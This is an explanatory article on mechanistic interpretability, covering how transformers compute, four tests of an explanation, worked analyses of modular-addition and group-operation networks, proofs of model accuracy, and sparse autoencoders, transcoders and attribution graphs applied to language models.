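# Can interpretability explain how large neural networks compute, and would that understanding yield faster algorithms?

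## What counts as an explanation of how a network computes its output?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them, using many examples, until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. A large language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what procedure the training has produced.

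Researchers can often inspect every step of a model's computation, because some developers publish their models' weights. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes these "open weights" models from fully open-source ones, whose training data and source code are also public. Anyone with the weights can run the model, record every intermediate number and repeat every multiplication. If the model answers a question correctly, this record shows each step that produced the answer, but not why the answer is right or whether the next one will be. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says that all these numbers "don't add up to an explanation". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe this as natural science in reverse: a physicist observes a phenomenon and looks for its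 formal description, whereas interpretability researchers start with the complete formal description and still do not understand the system.

### What happens in one forward pass

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

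One small example is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. One neuron computes max(0, x − y), the other computes max(0, y − x), and the output is the sum of their activations. The network has six weights: 1 and −1 for the first neuron, −1 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the output. Anyone can run it from that list, but it takes a moment's thought to see that it computes the distance between x and y.

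Language models use a larger architecture, the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a running total, since every layer takes it as input and adds its result back in. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass, and the model does one pass for every token it produces.

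Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so any later layer can use what any earlier layer has added. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have contributed to the vector outnumber its entries by a hundred to one.

The cost of a pass is easy to count. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weights model for code, sets out in its derivation. That makes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight per token. A dense model is one that uses all its weights for every token; with 32 billion weights it needs roughly 64 billion FLOPs per token. Attention adds some work that involves no weights, because it compares each token with the earlier ones. In the standard formula,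 which *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) restates, a pass costs about

2N + 2Lnd

A transformer's forward pass takes about 2N + 2Lnd FLOPs per token, where N is the number of weights, L the number of layers, n the length of the text in tokens and d the width of the attention layers. The second term is for attention. In a transformer of the usual proportions, N is about 12Ld², so the attention term is n/(12d) times the first. With a width of 5,000, attention adds about 3% for a text of 2,000 tokens and doubles the total at 60,000 tokens. If a model uses 64 billion operations per token, a person doing one every second would need about 2,000 years to compute a single token, and would learn only which token the model produces.

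### Behaviour and mechanism

A description of a network's behaviour records which outputs it produces for which inputs. It can be precise and useful without explaining how the network computes those outputs. Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). We can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves mathematics problems drawn at random from a simple distribution, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

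The difference matters because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. Such a model may score very well on anglers' photographs, but the score would not show that the model might fail on fish in the sea. A mechanistic explanation would show this, because it describes the computation that the weights carry out to produce the output, including the use of fingers.

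Behaviour is still relevant to a mechanistic explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the opposition between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best, since researchers have to characterise what a system does before they can look for the mechanism behind it. There is also no agreed standard for success. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

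Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and the names and comments that made the code readable are lost. In Olah's comparison, the weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory during a run. Single neurons, or combinations of neurons, correspond to the program's variables.

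No one can understand a language model by going through its inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Ordinary programs also have astronomically many possible inputs, but engineers can understand them because the code is a finite description that does not grow with the number of inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description. Olah concludes from this comparison that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. He also concludes that most of the work depends on finding the variables, since no one can understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for.

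The analogy is weakest here because a network, unlike a compiled program, never had variables that a person named. It is an assumption that suitable variables exist and that people could understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption explicitly, calling it the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and leave arguments for and against it to future work.

A feature, the network's counterpart of a meaningful variable, is a property of the input or intended output that the network represents internally. Early examples were neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that responded to curves or cars. Olah concedes that a good definition is hard to find. If any function of the input counted as a feature, then "car or cat" would be as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska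 and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formalises it as a subgraph, consisting of some of the network's nodes and some of the weighted connections between them.

Features are hard to find because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap, which works as long as only a few are active at a time. To separate the features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. To test whether a component matters, they use ablation, which means switching the component off or replacing its activation and seeing what changes.

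### Four tests of an explanation

People who claim to have explained part of a network can mean very different things. Four increasingly strict tests help tell these claims apart.

An account passes the *description test* if its interpretation of each part is correct. In the six-weight network, one neuron is active when x exceeds y and the other when y exceeds x. In large models, such interpretations are easy to produce and easy to get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues report that when people interpreted certain directions in BERT, an early language model, by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly, they arrived at very different meanings depending on which collection the texts came from. Even a correct interpretation may describe information the network does not use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between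 information that an observer can decode from a network's activations and information that later steps use, and point to language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require.

The *intervention test* therefore requires predicting what will happen when someone changes a part. If the first neuron of the small network is ablated, the output should drop to zero whenever x exceeds y and stay correct otherwise. The prediction has to be that specific, because a drop in performance shows only that the part was relevant, not what it did. Hu and colleagues take a warning from research on songbirds. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, it recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along, so its effect did not reveal the region's own function.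 Ablating part of a network can mislead in the opposite direction, because other components sometimes take over the missing work and a part that contributed a lot can look superfluous.

To pass the *prediction test*, an account must correctly predict the network's behaviour on inputs that nobody has run. A researcher who has only seen cases where x is at least as large as y might conclude that the small network subtracts y from x. In those cases subtraction always gives the right answer, and ablating the second neuron changes nothing, as the researcher would expect. But the account fails for x = 2, y = 5, where subtraction gives −3 and the network gives 3.

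The *reconstruction test* is the strictest. It requires a procedure that does the network's job without using the original weights. For the small network, that procedure is to subtract one number from the other and drop the sign. Sharkey and colleagues note that in 2020 Cammarata and co-workers replaced the curve-detecting parts of a real vision network with simple handcrafted ones. This reconstructed only part of the network. The new procedure must also follow from the explanation. A second network trained to imitate the first wouldn't use the original weights either, but nobody would understand how either network works.

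An account can partly pass any of these tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A claim of success is therefore hard to assess without knowing how much of the network the account covers, for which inputs, and with how much error.

Published definitions of understanding fall at different points on this scale. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is the most demanding form of the prediction test. But the definition also accepts control alone, so a researcher who can reliably steer a model by altering one component meets it after passing little more than the intervention test. Their review treats handcrafted replacements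 as one of several ways to check a hypothesis, not as a requirement.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set different, stricter requirements. They require a mechanistic explanation to concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things really present in the network, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and be open to refutation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. "Subtract and drop the sign" passes the reconstruction test and is behaviourally faithful, but it never computes the two separate activations, so it is not explanatorily faithful to the six-weight network. Requiring explanatory faithfulness limits the possible speedup, because an explanation that reproduces every intermediate activation may provide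 a faster way to compute them but cannot leave any out.

### Two meanings of "faster"

A "faster" algorithm can mean one that gives the same or nearly the same outputs as the network for the same inputs, using fewer operations than a forward pass. In the small network, one subtraction and the removal of a sign replace six multiplications, three additions and two comparisons with zero. For the dense 32-billion-parameter model, a faster algorithm would have to use fewer than 64 billion FLOPs per token. Sharkey and colleagues list such speedups among the hoped-for uses of interpretability, which might, for instance, find parts of the computation that can be skipped without changing the final output.

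An explanation can also be a way to use less computation to answer a question about the network, such as what its output is on average or how often it fails. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. If x and y are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10,000 runs of the small network typically give its mean output to within about 0.002. A short integral gives the exact mean, 1/3, without running the network. A figure deduced from the weights this way is a mechanistic estimate. Christiano reports that ARC conjectures that such estimates improve faster than the best empirical method as the available computation grows, and he calls this conjecture bold.

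An explanation can succeed in one sense without succeeding in the other. A method could give a model's failure rate without helping to compute the model's answer to any particular prompt. A slimmed-down model could answer every prompt with less compute, but we would still have to count its failures to find its failure rate.

The most readable form of a computation is also not guaranteed to be efficient. Elhage and colleagues expect the readable and efficient forms to differ, and their own work gives an example. They multiply two of an attention head's weight matrices into one to make the head's structure visible. The result is mathematically equivalent, but they warn that running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient". For a running vector of 5,000 entries and a head of width 128, using the combined matrix would increase the multiplications per token from about 1.3 million to 25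 million.

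## Has any trained network been explained completely?

The six-weight network is an invented example. Among trained networks, the best-known candidate for a complete explanation is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse-engineered its algorithm. They came close, but how the MLP layer does its part remained unexplained for almost two more years.

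### Addition on a circle

The network has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 512 neurons and a running vector of 128 entries, for a total of about 227,000 weights. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest for thousands of rounds of training. Then its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, which researchers call grokking. Memorised examples could not produce correct answers for unseen pairs, so the weights had to contain some general procedure.

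The procedure resembles a clock face. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the first weights place a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113 and represent it by the cosine and sine of that angle. They do the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the four values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

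The result is the position of a + b on the circle. A full turn leaves a position unchanged, so multiples of 113 drop out without any step that subtracts them. The last weights compare this position with that of every candidate answer c, and the score of c is a weighted sum, over a few frequencies k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer.

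The same method modulo 7 is small enough to follow by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 1. At k = 1, the number 3 sits at 154° and 5 at 257°. The angles add up to 411°, a full turn plus 51°, and 51° is the position of 1. The candidates score as follows:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
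| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With the first frequency alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. With both, it leads by 1.60.

A single frequency separates the 113 candidate answers poorly. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost the same as the right answer's 1, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4 and the right answer's is 5.

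Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and activations, then tested it by ablation, removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss, the error that training minimises. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the remainder was noise that slightly hurt the network. The final weights read the MLP's activations along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers.

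They also replaced parts of the computation with formulas. When they substituted a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency for 433 of the 512 neurons, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and it gives a lower loss than the network when used in place of those scores. This comes close to passing the reconstruction test, and the task has so few inputs that anyone can check the prediction test on all of them.

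The explanation also accounts for grokking. The circular procedure formed between rounds 1,400 and 9,400 of training, while answers on unseen pairs were still poor, so accuracy alone would not have revealed it. Nanda and colleagues detected it by tracking how well the network did with only the five frequencies. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

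Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, can also learn trigonometric addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes it in one trained on modular addition with images in place of numbers.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Other networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in one of them so that its heads weighted all tokens equally. The procedure described above, which they call the Clock, uses attention to multiply sines and cosines. The network with fixed attention could not do this, but it still learned to add.

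It uses what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. Both numbers again sit on a circle, but the network takes the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. The line from the centre through the midpoint depends only on a + b. The MLP then doubles the midpoint's angle. This takes no multiplication of the inputs, only absolute values, which neurons can easily compute, as in the six-weight network. The resulting score of c at frequency k is

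|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus. The new first factor is the same for every c, so the right answer still scores highest. But its lead now depends on which two numbers make up the sum. Modulo 7, the right answer to 3 + 5 scores only 0.62 at k = 1 and 0.22 at k = 2, while the right answer to 4 + 4, which has the same sum, scores 1 at both. If the two points lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint falls near the centre and all the scores shrink towards zero.

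This difference allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the algorithms apart. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. The reduced network got only 33% of the sums right, because it failed on pairs whose midpoints lie near the circle's center. The complete network combines several circles, and two numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another.

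Small design choices determine which algorithm a network learns. When Zhong and colleagues gradually raised the strength of attention from none to full, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. So even a full explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same sums. Even some of the much smaller networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection still lack a full explanation.

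In both accounts, the MLP layer remained a black box. The researchers knew what went in and what came out, but had established the connection by running the layer on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out the mechanism for networks with fixed attention. Each neuron has its own shift φ. It computes the positive part of a cosine shifted by φ, and its effect on the score of c follows a cosine shifted by 2φ. The shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons amounts to adding up thin rectangles under a curve, the textbook way to approximate an integral. The integral has an exact solution:

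∫ max(0, cos(θ/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(θ − γ)

Here φ runs from −π to π, θ is the angle of a + b, and γ is the angle of c. The right-hand side is the cosine needed for the scores. In the network they studied most closely, the neurons' sum differs from the integral by 3% to 5%.

Oddly, Yip and colleagues also found that the scores of this supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98% of the variation accounted for against 86%. They traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term to the score that is large where the Pizza factor is close to zero, which compensates for the algorithm's weakness there. Zhong and colleagues had seen a term of the same form and judged that it hardly mattered, since their network got 99.7% of the sums right from its main circles alone. The two findings are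 compatible if the term changes the scores much more than it changes the answers. In that case, an account can predict nearly every answer and still omit a real part of the computation.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Ablations leave room for judgement about how much an explanation covers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a shortcut. The researchers turn the explanation into a program that reads the weights and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The program cannot assume the explanation is correct, so it must allow for every way the network might depart from it. An explanation does well if the bound is close to the true accuracy and the program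 needs little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers without an MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The table shows three of their proofs, with averages over the 151 networks.

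| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | If the network handles sequences of at most three distinct numbers, it handles the rest | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole account of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The next proof takes 16 times less compute than the cubic one but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

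The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true, and a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation would switch the unexplained part off, while a proof has to set it to the most damaging values. Suppose a score contains 100 unexplained errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the proof fails even though the network is almost certainly correct.

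The problem grows when errors pass through several steps. One matrix in these transformers, the product of several others, is very close to a simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues approximated the separate factors instead of the product, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't build up. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, as ARC, a funder of the work, does with its mechanistic estimates.

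The integral account of the MLP has the same weakness. Yip and colleagues could guarantee from the weights alone that the relative error of the approximation stays below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This bound is more than ten times the actual error, but it holds for every input, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and possible answers.

For most practical purposes, sampling would work better than the proof. If a network gets 99.9% of its answers right, testing it on 10,000 random sequences typically gives an estimate within 0.03 percentage points of its true accuracy. The proof adds certainty and a measure of how much somebody has understood about the network.

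### Rival explanations of the same networks

That measure helped in a dispute about combining elements of a group, which generalises modular addition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third, under which every combination can be undone. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which are combined by carrying out one after the other.

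*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks trained on such a task turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the matrices and compare the product with every candidate answer. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up and concluded instead that each neuron deals with one class of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place. On this account, the neuron stays near zero if the correct answer belongs to the class, and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside it.

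Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. Each of the earlier accounts described single neurons correctly, but neither established how the neurons work together. Their own account adds a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In the main case, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors, and the neurons' contributions add up so that a candidate's score depends only on how it relates to the right answer. This account also solved the older puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

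To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs. They built an idealised network from the explanation and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. They then bounded how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this bound, the real network is proven to answer that input correctly. Because of the symmetry in their account, a single run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 inputs.

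Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Proofs using the account based on classes could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. Proofs using the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, but nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks whose proofs failed did depart from the account, for instance by lacking neurons for some of the pairs, so the failures had helped identify networks that nobody understood yet.

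Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the translation into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. But they also found that ablations can appear to support a wrong explanation. They took a network where the class account cannot hold and repeated the interventions that had been evidence for that account, and the results pointed in the same direction. This is less of a worry for the addition network, where the evidence includes a replacement formula as well as ablations. The dispute over group operations is settled for about half of the networks trained on one group.

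### Do two networks run the same algorithm?

Explanations would be of limited use if every network needed its own investigation, so it would help to know when an existing explanation also applies to another network. Comparing written explanations is an unreliable way to find out, because Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without stating what it is.

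The researchers first alter parts of the first network that play no role in the task, so the resulting variants should still run the same algorithm. They then check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of the original network or to those of the second network. Closer means that a linear conversion turns one set of activations into the other with less error. They repeat the process with variants of the second network. The pair scores 0 if the variants are always closer to the network they were made from. If they are closer to the other network half the time, the pair scores 1 and the two networks count as equivalent.

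Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. Each transformer checks whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates, and each has 100 variants. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while a sorting algorithm compared with a counting one averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

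Sun and Toneva then applied the test to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to one many times its size. But they need to know the circuit before they can tell which parts are safe to alter, and Sun and Toneva couldn't explain why a few pairs from different families scored as high as they did. Even when two networks score high, researchers still have to work out the shared algorithm in at least one of them.

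### What the explanation saves

One run of the network that adds modulo 113 takes about 550,000 operations, estimated from its dimensions. The sum of five cosines takes about 2,200 operations to compute all 113 scores if the sines and cosines come from a table, and it is slightly more accurate than the network. Ordinary arithmetic takes two operations, an addition and a remainder.

Interpretability produced the first of these savings, a factor of about 250. The second, a factor of about 1,000, required someone to recognise that turning a circle in steps of 1/113 is addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues could recognise this because they had chosen the task and knew the rule before training. They learned an unusual way to add from the network, but it was slower than the one they already knew. The rules for finding the largest of four numbers and for combining rearrangements were also known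 beforehand. These cases show that a trained network can contain a procedure that needs much less computation, but not that studying the weights uncovers one that nobody knew. Finding an unknown procedure is the harder task for methods that extract programs automatically.

Understanding a network can also reduce the computation needed to answer questions about it. The cubic proof for the largest-of-four transformers took 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion, although the rule for finding a maximum was already known. The saving was much smaller for the group networks. In theory, the computation needed grows with the square of the number of group elements for Wu and colleagues' proof and with the cube for brute force. With 120 elements, the proof took 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.20 seconds.

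## How much of a large language model's computation can be traced?

Each addition network had one task, and the researchers knew its rule in advance. A language model learns a great many procedures from text, and nobody has a list of them. Many of its neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so most work on these models starts by looking for better units than neurons, although some researchers have recently returned to neurons. The next step is to find out how the units combine to produce an output, usually for one prompt at a time.

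### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder works at one point in the model, for instance on the running vector after a particular layer. Call that vector x. For each token, the autoencoder computes an activation fᵢ, zero or positive, for every feature i in its dictionary. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation (a constant vector is left out here):

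x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the activations, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could spread every vector over the whole dictionary, and no feature would need to mean anything in particular. A large λ leaves few features active per token, but the reconstruction loses detail.

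As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the activations. Suppose the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and x contains one of them with strength a. The objective is then lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 gives an activation of 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 gives zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) avoided this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token.

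The training objective does not measure meaning, so researchers label each feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes.

The reconstruction error also doesn't measure how much the missing detail matters to the model. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, then running the rest of the model. Its prediction error rose to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. That was a large loss for a substitution at a single point, but the figure is dated, since GPT-4 is from 2023. The closest newer figure comes from a more demanding test, in which researchers replaced every MLP layer at once.

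### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

A transcoder approximates a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder only describes the vector at one point. The transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output with few active features. Researchers who accept it as a substitute for the layer can then trace how features at one stage influence features at the next.

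*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used a cross-layer version of the transcoder. Each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can add to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains a person has to follow. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version put all of these features in layer 1. This may misrepresent the model if the model actually builds up the signal step by step.

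Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared one with 10 million features to the original, an 18-layer research model. To exclude easy cases, they used prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. The two models gave the same most likely next token 50% of the time. This figure can't be converted into Gao's, or the reverse, because they measure different things.

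The 50% figure applies only to the small research model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, the team trained a transcoder with 30 million features. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model, and it averaged 235 active features per token, compared with 88.

Making a model readable also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, an open-weights model. At two FLOPs per weight per token, that is enough to run the model on nearly 100 billion tokens. Using a transcoder takes further computation. With a running vector of 5,000 entries, computing which of 30 million features are active takes about 300 billion FLOPs per token, nearly five times as many as a full pass through a dense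 model with 32 billion weights.

### Tracing one answer

Because the replacement model is wrong half the time, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between every MLP output and its reconstruction, and add these differences back as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each earlier token) and the factors that rescale the vector between layers. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this is not evidence for the explanation because the error terms guarantee the match.

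The freezing makes the rest of the analysis simple. The total input to a feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A source s contributes to a target t

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between the two. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2. Software computes these numbers by working backwards from each target. The result is an attribution graph, with features, tokens, error terms and candidate outputs as nodes and the contributions as edges.

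Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The software first turns the contributions into shares, so that the absolute values of each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, through paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that Texas features supply 60% of the input to an output and Dallas features supply half of the input to Texas. The path from Dallas through Texas then counts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If Dallas also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.4. The software keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for roughly 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500.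 Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group them by hand into sets with a similar role.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". It might have memorised the connection between the two cities or found the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

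The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Pushing the Dallas features below zero weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the state is a real intermediate step. But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

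The question has since become a standard example. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups and labels the nodes in the open-weights model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Intervening on a group labelled as the first token of a capital city changed the most likely answer to "Texas", with 93% probability. When the intervention was on the group for Dallas and Texas, "Austin" remained the most likely answer, with 53% probability. Many of the groups hardly affected the answer.

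### How the model adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains two parallel routes. One estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for their combination, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route computes the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and a feature for numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The model's last layers combine the two results to give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

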